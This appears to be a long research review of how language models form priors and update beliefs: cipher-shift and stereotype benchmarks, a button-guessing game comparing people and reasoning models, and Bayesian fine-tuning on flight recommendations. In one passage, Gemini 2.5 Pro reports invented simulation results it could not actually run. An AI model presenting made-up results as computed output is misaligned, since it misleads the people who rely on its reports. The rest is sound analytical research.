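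ProteinWorld supplies a prior in the prompt, and Twenty Questions treats every animal on the model's list as equally likely at the start. The results therefore show how well models update, but not what priors they formed in training.

Without reasoning, all five models updated badly on both tasks. By the end, the probability they assigned to the right answer was more than 30 percentage points below the probability assigned by a Bayesian program that chose its own experiments or questions. In a smaller ProteinWorld example with four equally likely proteins, one measurement favoured "Xylocorein" over "Nebulase" by about 29 to 1 and practically ruled out the other two.

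| Protein | Gemma-4-31B without reasoning | Gemma-4-31B with reasoning | Correct posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xylocorein | 64.3% | 96.7% | 96.7% |
| Nebulase | 35.7% | 3.3% | 3.3% |

An inspector who assumed that the first set of answers followed Bayes' rule would infer a prior of about 16 to 1 against Xylocorein, even though the prompt had made the two proteins equally likely.

When reasoning was turned on, the three models that support it came close to the correct posterior in ProteinWorld however many experiments they had run, and Gemma-4-31B identified proteins as well as the Bayesian program did. Most of the remaining errors were in arithmetic. Reasoning helped less in Twenty Questions, but Gemma-4-31B's updates stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

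Gemini 2.5 Pro could not solve a harder version of ProteinWorld, in which the likelihoods have no exact formula, by reasoning alone. It determined that it needed a simulation, but it could not run one and reported invented results. For example, it gave 85% to a protein whose correct probability was 26%. When Filbry and colleagues let it run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and gave that protein 27%.

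## Priors inferred from token probabilities in ciphers and stereotype questions

A model's typed answer shows which option it picked but not how strongly it favoured that option. If the possible answers are a short, fixed list, a researcher with access to token probabilities can read the whole distribution. Cheng and colleagues used these probabilities to infer priors about ciphers and social stereotypes. Unlike the chains of predictions that Zhu and Griffiths used, this method doesn't require the model to draw its answers at random from a posterior.

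They treat the prior as the unknown in an inverse problem, in which one works backwards from observed effects to their cause.

### From answer probabilities to a prior

A stereotype question can have three possible answers: one that fits the stereotype, one that goes against it, and "unknown". Cheng and colleagues describe the probabilities of these answers with log-ratios. A log-ratio is the natural logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability to that of a reference answer, here "unknown". A log-ratio of 0 means the two answers are equally likely, and −1 means the reference is about 2.7 times as likely as the other answer.

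Each answer's probability is *e* raised to the power of its log-ratio, divided by the total of these values for all the answers, with the reference counted as 1. For example, log-ratios of −1 for the stereotyped answer and −2 for the anti-stereotyped one give values of 0.37 and 0.14. With the reference, the total is 1.50, so the probabilities are 0.24 for the stereotyped answer, 0.09 for the anti-stereotyped one and 0.67 for the reference.

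Bayes' rule multiplies a prior by a likelihood, and multiplying two numbers means adding their logarithms. Cheng and colleagues can therefore write the log-ratios for prompt *i* as a sum:

$$y_i = u + \delta_i + \text{noise}$$

Here *y* is the observed log-ratio and *u* is the log-ratio of the prior, which is the same for every prompt. The term δ is the evidence that a particular prompt gives for an answer, relative to the reference. The noise covers any other variation between prompts.

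They assume that the noise follows a bell curve with variance σ². They also need a prior of their own about *u*, and choose a bell curve centred on zero (all answers equally likely) with variance 1/τ. For each log-ratio, the best estimate from *m* prompts is the value of *u* that minimizes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big((y_i - \delta_i) - u\big)^2 + \tau\sigma^2 u^2$$

The first term penalizes a poor fit to the data, and the second penalizes values far from zero. Setting the derivative to zero gives

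$$u = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{m}(y_i - \delta_i)}{m + \tau\sigma^2}$$

This is the average log-ratio after subtracting the evidence, pulled slightly towards zero. With 200 prompts, τ = 1 and a noise standard deviation of 2, the denominator is 204, so an average of −1 becomes −0.98. Cheng and colleagues find the minimum with an iterative optimizer, which this simple version doesn't need.

The uncertainty estimate comes from a Laplace approximation, which fits a bell curve around the best estimate, with a width that depends on how sharply the penalty rises on either side. The penalty here is a parabola, so the approximation is exact. The standard deviation is σ/√(*m* + τσ²), or 0.14 in the example. Samples from this curve, converted to probabilities, give the 95% credible intervals.

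### Evidence that every prompt shares

The formula works only if the researcher knows how much evidence each prompt contains. In their tests on language models, Cheng and colleagues used prompts they assumed favoured no answer, so they subtracted nothing.

Suppose every prompt had carried one unit of evidence for the stereotyped answer. The observed log-ratios of −1 and −2 would then come from a prior with log-ratios of −2 and −2, or probabilities of 0.11, 0.11 and 0.79. This prior gives the two groups equal probability, whereas the uncorrected prior makes the stereotyped answer 2.7 times as likely as its opposite.

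This mistake can't be detected from the data, because adding a constant to the prior's log-ratio and subtracting it from the evidence in every prompt leaves the predictions unchanged. More prompts of the same kind would only narrow the interval around the wrong value. The researchers' bell curve over *u* gives more weight to one solution than the other, but only because it gives more weight to values near zero.

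Cheng and colleagues validated the method on synthetic data. They invented a prior over 26 answers, generated log-ratios from it, and added evidence that favoured one of two answers. Their method, which subtracted the exact evidence, recovered the prior closely, while a plain average of the outputs mixed the prior with the evidence. In the tests on language models there was no evidence to subtract, so the method was just a plain average of log-ratios with a little shrinkage.

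### Guessing the shift of a random string

A shift cipher moves every letter forward in the alphabet by a fixed number of places. With a shift of 1, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?". Cheng and colleagues generated 200 strings of random letters and asked each model which shift, from 0 to 25, had produced the string. Random letters contain no hidden message, so they provide no evidence for one shift over another, and a model with no preference would give each shift a probability of 3.8%.

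Cheng and colleagues tested three small models: Google's Gemma 3 with 1 billion and 4 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama 3.2 with 3 billion. All three clearly preferred some shifts over others. The Gemma models favoured a few low shifts, and the larger one had a dominant peak at a single low shift. Llama spread its probability more widely and put more of it on higher shifts. The researchers suggest that the peak may reflect the traditional Caesar cipher, which uses a shift of 3.

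An uneven prior is reasonable here because some shifts are more common than others. However, every prompt described the text as encrypted with "a Caesar cipher". If that name raised the probability the model gave to 3, the peak reflects evidence in the prompt at least as much as a general expectation about ciphers. Repeating the test with the neutral term "shift cipher" would show how much the name contributed. The new result would still depend on its wording, because a model can't answer without some prompt. It is therefore more accurate to call the original result a prior given this prompt template.

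Tokenization could also have produced some of the difference between the two model families. Gemma's tokenizer splits numbers into digits, so "1" is both a complete answer and the start of every answer from 10 to 19. A program that didn't check whether the answer ended there would assign the combined probability of all eleven answers to a shift of 1. Llama 3's tokenizer represents each of these numbers as one token, which avoids the problem.

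### How common ciphers affect decoding

The cipher test builds on *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023), which examined whether training on next-word prediction affects models even in tasks where probability shouldn't matter. Decoding a shift cipher is such a task, because one simple procedure works for every shift and every message.

Judging by C4, a large collection of web text, the most common shifts are 1, 3 and 13. A shift of 1 is the simplest example, 3 is associated with Caesar, and people in online forums use 13 to hide spoilers. GPT-4 decoded 82% of messages with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3 and about half with a shift of 13. Its accuracy was below 3% for every other shift, including 2. If GPT-4 had learned the general procedure, a shift of 2 should have been about as easy as 1 or 3.

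The probability of the message mattered too. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of ordinary sentences but only 13% of sequences with unlikely, shuffled words. McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{message} \mid \text{cipher text}) \propto P(\text{cipher text} \mid \text{message}) \times P(\text{message})$$

For a perfect decoder, the likelihood is zero for every message except the right one, so the prior over messages makes no difference. If a model decodes the cipher imperfectly, several messages remain possible, and the prior favours the one that looks most like ordinary text. *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), an expanded version of the work, gives examples of such errors. Where the original message said that names "were chanted for security reasons", GPT-4 wrote that they "were changed". Given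 a sentence about a university professor encoded with a shift of 10, it produced "To be or not to be" and the lines that follow. When a model can barely decode the cipher, its answer comes almost entirely from its prior, which gives famous quotations a high probability.

Four of the five models in the expanded version were noticeably better at a shift of 13 than at neighbouring shifts. The exception, Gemini 1.0, could hardly decode any ciphers. Claude 3 also did well on some rare shifts, which suggests it had learned a more general procedure.

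Frequency doesn't fully explain GPT-4's performance, since it did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with a shift of 13, which is by far the most common in C4. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training data may contain a different mix of documents, since 13 appears mostly in forums and the other two mostly in explanations of ciphers. They also counted documents that mention a cipher, whether or not these contain encoded text to learn from.

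These results support the idea that models learn which ciphers are common, but they concern how well a model decodes a known shift. Cheng and colleagues measured which shift a model expects when the shift is unknown, and a model could decode a shift well without expecting it. The overall frequency of each shift would also predict a peak at 13 instead of at a low shift. Counting shifts only in documents that contain the words "Caesar cipher" might give a better prediction, since forum users usually call a shift of 13 "rot13".

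The follow-up paper *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) found smaller effects of the same kind in o1, a model OpenAI trained to reason before answering and released in September 2024. The model's accuracy on shift ciphers rose from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable. On the original tests, o1 did about equally well on common and rare versions of a task, but a gap reappeared on harder tests. For example, it was better at sorting words that all began with "i" into alphabetical order than into reverse order.

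Counting reasoning tokens revealed effects that were hidden when only accuracy was measured. When o1 formed acronyms from the first letters of words, it was right every time, and with second letters, a much rarer task, it was right 99.9% of the time. But it used far more reasoning tokens for the second letters.

### Different distributions behind one bias score

Cheng and colleagues then studied stereotypes using the Bias Benchmark for QA, which Parrish and colleagues introduced in *BBQ* (2021). Its questions cover nine social dimensions. Some are ambiguous because the accompanying passage doesn't contain the answer. For example, a passage might describe a grandfather and his grandson trying to book a taxi, followed by a question about which of them was uncomfortable using the phone. The correct answer is "unknown". Cheng and colleagues used only the ambiguous questions. They read each model's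 probabilities for the options A, B and C, and relabelled the options as stereotyped, anti-stereotyped or unknown. This was straightforward for six dimensions: age, disability, gender identity, race and ethnicity, religion, and sexual orientation.

The benchmark's own bias score for ambiguous questions multiplies the error rate by a measure of how lopsided the errors are. If *S* and *A* are the shares of stereotyped and anti-stereotyped answers, the error rate is *S* + *A*, and the score is

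$$(S + A)\left(\frac{2S}{S + A} - 1\right) = S - A$$

*BharatBBQ* (2025), a benchmark of the same kind for India, defines its score directly as this difference. A single difference can't show how often the model guesses. These two invented models have the same score:

| Model | Stereotyped | Anti-stereotyped | Unknown | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usually guesses | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
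| Usually answers "unknown" | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.25 |

Cheng and colleagues found that Gemma 3 4B had positive bias scores of similar size for disability and religion, but its answer probabilities differed between the two. On disability, the model gave little probability to "unknown" and a substantial amount to each of the other answers. On religion, it gave "unknown" most of the probability, with more of the rest on the stereotyped answer than on the anti-stereotyped one. The smaller Gemma model often gave the stereotyped and anti-stereotyped answers similar probabilities without giving "unknown" a majority, so its bias score could be low even though it was making guesses that the passage didn't support.

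Cheng and colleagues' example about age is less convincing. Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B both had large positive scores and gave little probability to "unknown". They say Gemma leaned more strongly towards the stereotyped answer, in a way the score didn't fully capture. But you can work out *S* and *A* from *S* − *A* and the share of "unknown", so two models that match on both must have the same distribution. Either the models' scores differed, or the score and the inferred prior summarize their answers differently.

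The inferred prior could well differ from the model's average probabilities, because averaging log-ratios isn't the same as averaging probabilities. The benchmark pairs each negative question with a non-negative one, such as who was *comfortable* using the phone. Suppose that for both questions a model gives the grandfather a probability of 90%, the grandson 1%, and "unknown" 9%. The grandfather is the stereotyped answer to one question and the anti-stereotyped answer to the other. Both average log-ratios are therefore about 0.05, and the inferred prior gives "unknown" a probability of 32%, whereas a plain average of the probabilities would give the correct 9%.

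The three-way breakdown is better than a single score, and anyone who uses the benchmark should report it. But for ambiguous questions, a table of average probabilities would give the same breakdown with less risk of distortion.

### Precise estimates and what they leave open

Cheng and colleagues take their narrow credible intervals as a sign that the priors are well identified. But the intervals measure how precisely the method has estimated an average, assuming its equation is right, not how consistently the model behaves. In the earlier example with 200 prompts and a noise standard deviation of 2, the interval extends 0.27 on either side of the estimate, but the log-ratio on a new prompt could easily differ from the estimate by 3 or 4.

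The intervals are probably too narrow even for the average. The equation treats prompts as independent, but *BBQ* generates many questions from as few as 25 templates per category. If 2,000 questions come from 25 templates, and nearly all the variation is between templates, a correct interval would be about nine times as wide. The equation also treats the noise in the two log-ratios as unrelated, but both contain the probability of "unknown", so they tend to move together.

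Neither correction would deal with shared evidence, which the ambiguous questions contain. A careful reader who believed that most grandfathers dislike phones would still answer "unknown", because the passage doesn't say what happened. A high probability for "unknown" may therefore reflect good reading rather than a lack of stereotypes. Comparing the stereotyped and anti-stereotyped answers is safer, because evidence for "unknown" lowers both log-ratios by the same amount and cancels out when you subtract one from the other.

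Cheng and colleagues say that existing benchmarks don't explain why a model has its preferences, and they offer the inferred prior as an extra layer of explanation. But with no evidence subtracted, the prior is an average of those same preferences, so it would be circular to say that a model picks stereotyped answers because of it. Their more cautious description of the prior as a summary of the model's preferences fits their results much better.

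The prior would explain more if it also predicted answers to other questions. The benchmark has versions in which extra information settles the answer, sometimes in line with the stereotype and sometimes against it. Suppose a model's prior log-odds for the stereotyped answer over the anti-stereotyped one are 1, and the extra information shifts them by 3 in either direction. The log-odds should then be 4 when the information supports the stereotype and −2 when it contradicts it. Ignoring "unknown", the model would be right 98% of the time in the first case and 88% in the second. The average of the two log-odds, 1, should match the log-odds for the ambiguous version. If it didn't, adding a fixed prior to the evidence would be a poor description of the model.

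In *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution*, Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) come closer to showing that a prior causes a model's behaviour. When they asked an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to count a row of identical letters, it favoured common numbers such as multiples of ten and was right only 11.5% of the time. Adding "do not rely on your prior knowledge" to the prompt raised its accuracy to 49%. The same instruction raised accuracy at forming acronyms from 13% to 46%, but helped little with shift ciphers. The instruction contains no information about the right answer, so the model must already have been able to do better.

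They also measured the prior separately for ciphers, by asking the model to guess the answer before it saw the encoded text. They then compared these guesses with what each layer would have produced if it were the last. Most layers matched the guesses on nearly all questions or on none. Fine-tuning a single layer raised accuracy to 72% on counting and above 99% on the other two tasks, though none of the test answers appeared in the fine-tuning data. The remaining counting errors depended on the length of the row, not on how common the number was. Fine-tuning may also have taught the model some of the task, since it brought smaller gains on tasks where the prior hardly matters. Two attempts to weaken the prior by editing a single direction in the activations brought no significant improvement.

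### Tracing a prior back to training data

None of this shows where a prior came from. All three models that Cheng and colleagues tested had learned from general text and then gone through instruction tuning, in which developers train a model to follow requests and behave as an assistant. A preference for "unknown" on questions about religion could easily come from this later stage. It could also come from the benchmark, which has been public since 2021 and may have entered the training data. Running the same questions on versions of the models without instruction tuning would help separate these possibilities.

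Linking these priors to the training text would require counts from the data the model trained on. Cipher shifts are fairly easy to count, and the 26 shifts provide enough variety to test whether the prior rises and falls with frequency. Stereotypes are harder to count because a text can mention one to reject it, and counting words that appear together would not separate those texts from ones that endorse the stereotype.

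Even a close match would leave other explanations open, since shifts that are common in text may also be easier to learn or more prominent in the prompt. The most direct evidence would come from training two identical models on the same text, except that one also sees many more examples of a particular shift, such as 7. If the prior for 7 rose only in that model, and under several prompt wordings, the extra examples would be the cause.

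## People and reasoning models compared on the same inference task

A person and a language model can give similar answers while starting from different expectations or weighing the evidence differently. In *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) had 46 people and 28 language models play the same game to tell these differences apart. The game's rules fix the correct prior and likelihood, so every departure from Bayes' rule is measurable.

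### A game with one biased button

The game has four buttons, A to D, which show red or green when pressed. One button shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%. The player presses one button per round for 2 to 15 rounds and sees its colour each time. Up to three buttons may be unavailable in any round. The player then names the biased button. Only this final answer scores points, so the earlier presses serve only to gather evidence. People played 100 games each on a screen, and the models played at least 1,400 each through text.

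Each button starts with a prior of 25%. A red is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times as likely from the biased button as from any other, and a green is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 times as likely. After *r* reds and *g* greens from a button, its posterior is therefore proportional to

$$1.8^{\,r} \times 0.2^{\,g}$$

In one 15-round game, button A gave three reds and one green, C gave five reds and two greens, and B and D each gave one red and one green. The posterior probabilities are about 44% for A, 29% for C and 14% each for B and D. A is the best answer even though C gave more reds, because a green counts heavily against a button and C gave two.

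The best way to gather evidence is to press whichever available button is currently most likely to be the biased one. A player who does this and then names the most probable button wins 68% of games, while a player who guesses wins 25%.

### Poor evidence or poor inference

A player can fall short of 68% by pressing the wrong buttons or drawing the wrong conclusion from the results. Guiomar and colleagues separate the two by having the ideal player give the final answer from the evidence the player gathered. *Sampling loss* is 68% minus the ideal player's success rate with that evidence. *Inference loss* is that rate minus the player's own.

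With the evidence that people gathered, the ideal player would have won 66.5% of games, but people won 60.8%. Gathering evidence imperfectly lowered their win rate by 1.5 percentage points, and misjudging that evidence lowered it by 5.8.

| Player | Games won | Sampling loss (points) | Inference loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60.8% | 1.5 | 5.8 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning effort | 45.1% | 7.3 | 15.6 |
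| GPT-5, extended reasoning | 59.7% | 6.4 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, low reasoning effort | 37.8% | 7.4 | 22.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, extended reasoning | 61.2% | 4.6 | 2.2 |
| Centaur 70B | about 29% | 7.4 | about 32 |

GPT-5 with extended reasoning won almost as often as people did. It gathered worse evidence than they did but was better at judging the evidence it had.

Across the eight models that played at both reasoning settings, extended reasoning cut inference loss by 10.9 points on average and sampling loss by 3.0. The reductions varied a lot between models. Grok 3 mini, for example, lost less than 2 points at inference even with little reasoning, so it had almost nothing to gain. Among 19 open models, whether a model was trained for extended reasoning accounted for 86% of the variation in success, while size alone accounted for 9%.

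The contrast between 10.9 and 3.0 partly reflects how the game works. No model lost more than 12.6 points to bad button presses, whereas random final answers after ideal presses would lose 43. Extended reasoning removed about four fifths of the inference loss and more than a third of the sampling loss, a smaller difference than the raw figures suggest. Some of the models' sampling loss may also have little to do with strategy, because a model could waste a round by naming an unavailable button, while the screen prevented people from pressing one.

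Guiomar and colleagues argue that reasoning did more than give the models extra computation. At high effort, gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, wrote roughly 8,000 to 12,000 tokens per button press and only 2,000 to 5,000 before its final answer, yet the eight models on average gained most on the final answer. The argument would be more persuasive if gpt-oss-20b had shown the same pattern, but it gained about 7 points on the final answer and 6 on the button presses.

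The first version of the paper, from February 2026, also singled out the best quarter of the human players, who scored about 7 points above the average. This gap is poor evidence that some people are better at the game, though some may well be. Over 100 games each, equally skilled players would produce a gap of about 6 points by luck.

### Fitting the same choice model to everyone

The losses show where accuracy disappears but not how. Guiomar and colleagues therefore fitted one model of choice to people and language models alike. For the final answer it has the form

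$$P(\text{choose } j) \propto \omega_j \, e^{\kappa h_j}$$

where *h* is the player's remembered evidence for button *j*. The main parameters are:

- **Memory (β)** sets how much each round counts. At zero every round counts equally, as Bayes' rule requires. Positive values discount older evidence, and negative values give the earliest rounds the most weight.
- **Sharpness (κ)** governs the step from belief to choice. At zero the player ignores the evidence. At 1, with perfect memory and no preferences, the answer is a random draw from the posterior. At high values the player always picks the most probable button.
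- **Preferences (ω)** favour some buttons whatever the evidence.
- **Repetition (γ)** raises the chance of pressing the same button again while gathering evidence.

A separate sharpness parameter applies to the button presses and grows as evidence accumulates. Another parameter measures how well the player avoids unavailable buttons.

People's final sharpness was 1.71. If one button is twice as probable as another, a player with this sharpness picks the more probable one 77% of the time, compared with 67% for a player who samples from the posterior. The difference matters for the chains of predictions that Zhu and Griffiths used on GPT-4, because the proof that those chains converge requires a sharpness of exactly 1. People's memory value was 0.08, so evidence from ten rounds earlier counted for a little under half as much as the latest evidence.

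With extended reasoning, all eight models had memory values close to zero. The averages of three other parameters moved as follows:

| Fitted parameter | People | Eight models, low effort | Eight models, extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness of the final answer | 1.71 | 0.87 | 1.80 |
| Sharpness of button presses | 1.74 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Preference for A in the final answer | 26% | 46% | 39% |

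The paper's title is about half right. Reasoning brought the models close to people in how they turned beliefs into final answers. Their button presses remained much less responsive to evidence than people's, and they kept a clear preference for A. Their inference loss fell from about 14 points to 3, below people's, so "more accurate" describes that change better than "more human".

The preference for A could be a prior. A player who thought from the start that A was more likely to be biased would make the same choices as one who believed all four buttons were equally likely but had a habit of answering "A", so the formula can't separate the two. For GPT-5 with extended reasoning, the fitted preference for A is 37%. If this preference is a prior, it corresponds to a prior of about 31%, because sharpness multiplies the prior along with the evidence.

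### Why Centaur played near chance

Centaur, a Llama model fine-tuned on behavioural experiments, should be the model most likely to play like a person. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) presented it in *Centaur* as a foundation model of human cognition. Pirolli (2025) reports in *Not Even Wrong* that the training set contained more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 tasks, and that Centaur predicted people better than the specialised model for every task.

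In the button game, the large Centaur model won only about 29% of games and the small one about 28%. Their fitted parameters were very different from people's. The large model's final sharpness was 0.07, so its answers hardly depended on the colours it had seen, and it had a 73% preference for A. While it was gathering evidence, its odds of repeating its last choice were about five times what the other parameters would predict.

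Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, offer a likely explanation. Centaur learned to predict a person's next choice from that person's earlier choices, which is easier than playing alone. Suppose someone chooses between two slot machines, and the better machine becomes the worse one halfway through. A rule that always repeats the person's last choice will predict nearly every choice, since people rarely switch. But the same rule may never switch if it plays by itself. When Namazova and colleagues ran Centaur on such a task, it never switched in some runs, and the ordinary Llama model adapted better even though it was worse at prediction.

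Centaur doesn't fail at every task. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) describes a test by Centaur's developers using a game that separates players who plan ahead from those who repeat whatever was rewarded. Playing alone, Centaur reproduced the human mix of the two strategies. It's unclear how much of Centaur's near-chance result is due to the fine-tuning, because Centaur had to answer in a single token without reasoning, and Llama 3.3 70B, which has no such fine-tuning, won only about 31% of games under the same restriction. The safer conclusion is that training on human choices did not give Centaur the human strategy for the game where it performed near chance, and Pirolli is right to separate predicting behaviour from modelling cognition.

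### Judgements that depend on background knowledge

Everyday judgements depend on expectations that people and models bring with them, whereas the prompt in the button game supplies everything a Bayesian needs. For *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026), Kamath, Madathil and colleagues collected 210 questions that call for such judgements. For example, given an accident on the highway, how likely is it, from 0 to 100, that traffic was worse than usual? Between 25 and 30 people answered each question, and eight reasoning models answered each one 30 times.

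Models and people agreed most on items that people found very likely or very unlikely. On items in between, the models tended to avoid the middle of the scale, while a new group of people gave much the same ratings as the original group. The models' ratings also varied less than people's on almost every item. Raising the temperature or assigning personas did not produce human levels of variation.

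In a follow-up on 30 items, Kamath and colleagues found no case in which higher reasoning effort significantly changed a model's median rating. This fits the results of the button game if reasoning mainly helps a model work out what follows from a given prior and likelihood. More reasoning may not change the ratings when the disagreement is about the prior itself, such as how often accidents delay traffic.

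The difference in variation is harder to interpret because the human spread comes from pooling different people's answers, as it did with the lifespan chains. Pooling all the models' answers made the comparison fairer and narrowed the gap, but did not close it. The missing middle ratings are stronger evidence that people and models have different expectations, although people never agreed closely on a middling rating either.

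### How the fitted numbers depend on the formula

Guiomar and colleagues revised their choice model between February and November 2026, and some parameter estimates changed greatly. Centaur 70B lost more than 99% of its remembered evidence every round in the February fit but keeps about 94% in the November fit. Neither number means much, because a player that ignores the evidence makes the same choices however much it remembers. The change for Llama 3.1 405B is more worrying because its final answers did depend somewhat on the evidence. Its fit went from strong forgetting to giving early evidence the most weight.

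This can happen even when the overall fit is good. The November model predicted every player's choices better than a baseline built from how often that player chose each button. But the improvement was nearly as large for Centaur 70B as for people, so much of it probably comes from parts of the model unrelated to inference, such as repetition and avoiding unavailable buttons.

Two well-established formulas can explain the same answers, though only one of them includes a prior. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4 and three other models for the probabilities of events and their combinations. The answers broke the rules of probability in much the same way as people's do, as if each estimate were pulled towards one half. Suppose a model's underlying probability is 0.9 and it answers 0.82. It may have combined eight imagined cases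 with a flat prior, or it may have no prior and misread one case in ten. Both give 0.82 on average. Zhu and Griffiths favour the Bayesian account on theoretical grounds but accept that the answers don't show which account is right. Some newer models show less inconsistency to explain. In *Latent Coherence* (2026), which tests a different rule of probability, two of seven frontier models were consistent to within about two percentage points on average.

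A formula designed for people may also fit a language model without accurately describing its behaviour. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) applied the same formula for strategic play to people and language models, and its parameters matched the language models' behaviour only weakly and in part. Simulations using the formula fitted to GPT-5 reproduced GPT-5's average payoff but not how often it switched.

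The button game may provide an example. Guiomar and colleagues publish what gpt-oss-20b wrote about the 15-round game described earlier. At low effort, it wrote that C had come up red twice and answered C. At high effort, it calculated the share of reds for each button, three in four for A and five in seven for C, and answered A. Bayes' rule also gives A here, but comparing shares can give a different answer. If one button had given a single red and another eight reds and a green, the first would have the higher share of reds, while Bayes' rule would favour the second by about 12 to 1. Written reasoning isn't always a faithful record of how a model reached its answer, but if gpt-oss-20b did compare shares, its fitted memory and sharpness describe a calculation it didn't perform.

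In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) used a program-writing system to search for short programs that predict each player's moves in repeated rock-paper-scissors, rather than choosing one formula in advance. The best programs for people and for Gemini 2.5 Pro both learned the value of each move and tracked the opponent, but Gemini's tracked the opponent in more detail. Such a search can find strategies that nobody thought of, though the researchers caution that the programs may not match the real causes of behaviour.

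Looking inside a model could help researchers choose between formulas that fit its behaviour equally well. Guiomar and colleagues began to do this by training linear probes on gpt-oss-20b's activations, but they describe the evidence as correlational. A probe can succeed even if the model doesn't use the information the probe finds. In this game, the correct posterior, the fitted memory and the share of reds also tend to rise and fall together, so a probe trained to find one may pick up another.

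## Students taught by a Bayesian assistant

In the button game, an ideal Bayesian player served only as a standard of comparison for the models, but such a program can also be used to train them. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three small language models to imitate the Bayesian Assistant, a program that recommends flights. The researchers wrote the program's prior and update rule.

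### The flight task

In each of five rounds, the assistant sees three new flights, each with a departure time, duration, number of stops and price. It recommends one, and a simulated user then reveals which flight they prefer.

For each feature, the user's preference is −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, where −1 is a strong preference for low values (such as low prices) and 1 a strong preference for high ones. Four features with five possible preferences give 625 combinations. Qiu and colleagues dropped the user who is indifferent to everything, which leaves 624. The user scores every flight and picks the highest score, choosing at random if there is a tie:

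$$\text{score} = \sum_{\text{features}} \text{preference} \times \text{feature value (scaled from 0 to 1)}$$

The Bayesian Assistant starts from a uniform prior over the 624 users. After each choice, it updates by Bayes' rule, averages the possible preferences weighted by their probabilities, and recommends the flight that scores highest under this average.

As an example of one update, suppose price is the only feature and the user picks the cheapest of three flights with different prices. A user who prefers low prices would always do this, and an indifferent user would do it a third of the time.

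| Preference on price | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| Likelihood of picking the cheapest | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Posterior | 3/7 | 3/7 | 1/7 | 0 | 0 |

The average preference is now about −0.64, so the program would recommend the cheapest flight next time. (The likelihood formula that Qiu and colleagues print is cruder. It treats every user who could have made the choice alike, which would give 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0. With four features most users rarely face ties, so the difference hardly matters.)

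The program can't tell whether this user's preference is strong or weak, however often the user picks the cheapest flight. It needs to see trade-offs, such as the user paying more for a shorter flight. Even with four features, it can't tell some users apart, because doubling all of a user's preferences changes none of their choices. The 624 users therefore have at most 544 different patterns of choice, and the uniform prior gives double weight to 80 of them. Whether a prior is flat depends on how you list the possibilities, as Wu's die example showed.

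### What the students learned

Qiu and colleagues generated ten conversations per user, or 6,240 in all, and trained Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B as students to predict the assistant's recommendations. In *Bayesian teaching*, the recommendations come from the Bayesian Assistant. In *oracle teaching*, they come from an assistant that already knows the user's preferences and always recommends the right flight. After each round, Qiu and colleagues tested the students on new flights, where guessing would be right 33% of the time. The table gives accuracy after the first and fifth rounds.

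| Model | Original | Oracle-taught | Bayesian-taught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 37% → 37% | 50% → 61% | 57% → 76% |
| Llama | 36% → 38% | 48% → 62% | 57% → 75% |
| Qwen | 37% → 37% | 43% → 53% | 55% → 68% |

The teacher's own accuracy rose from 58% to 81%. The original models were barely better than chance and learned almost nothing from the user's choices. Gemma did no better with 30 rounds or with instructions to think step by step. Putting the Bayesian Assistant's current beliefs about the user into the prompt only moved Gemma's accuracy from 37% to 38%. So the original model had trouble acting on preferences as well as inferring them, and better updating can't be the only reason teaching raised its accuracy.

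People found the task hard too. Qiu and colleagues had 720 participants act as assistants to 48 of the simulated users, and after five rounds the participants were right 47% of the time, compared with 51% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 42% for GPT-4.1 Mini. These are all older models, and *BayesBench* reports that larger models accumulate evidence better, at least among seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. But in *Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization*, Hwang, Mitra and colleagues (2026) found that newer small models still scored only 40% to 42% on the flight task without training, with up to 25 interactions per user. They tested Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 models with 4 to 9 billion parameters. Qiu and colleagues leave open whether Bayesian teaching would help much larger models or models trained to reason before answering.

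*Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026), by two of the original researchers, reports that the Bayesian-taught students agree with their teacher, the Bayesian assistant, about 80% of the time. When Tsvilodub and colleagues retested the Gemma students, the Bayesian-taught one agreed with the Bayesian assistant on 84% of recommendations and the oracle-taught one on 69%. A student and teacher with accuracies of 76% and 81% would agree only about 64% of the time if their mistakes were unrelated. Some of the extra agreement must come from users whose preferences are hard for any assistant to infer because their earlier choices reveal little.

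When the Bayesian-taught student disagreed with the program, it gave an average probability of 52% to the program's second choice and 17% to its last. For the oracle-taught student, the figures were 48% and 26%. You would expect near misses like these from a student with roughly the teacher's beliefs and some noise.

### Why wrong guesses taught better than right answers

The Bayesian Assistant recommends the wrong flight about 40% of the time over the five rounds, mostly because it has little information at first. Van Steenkiste and Linzen had expected imitating the assistant's best guesses to teach students to stay uncertain and to update.

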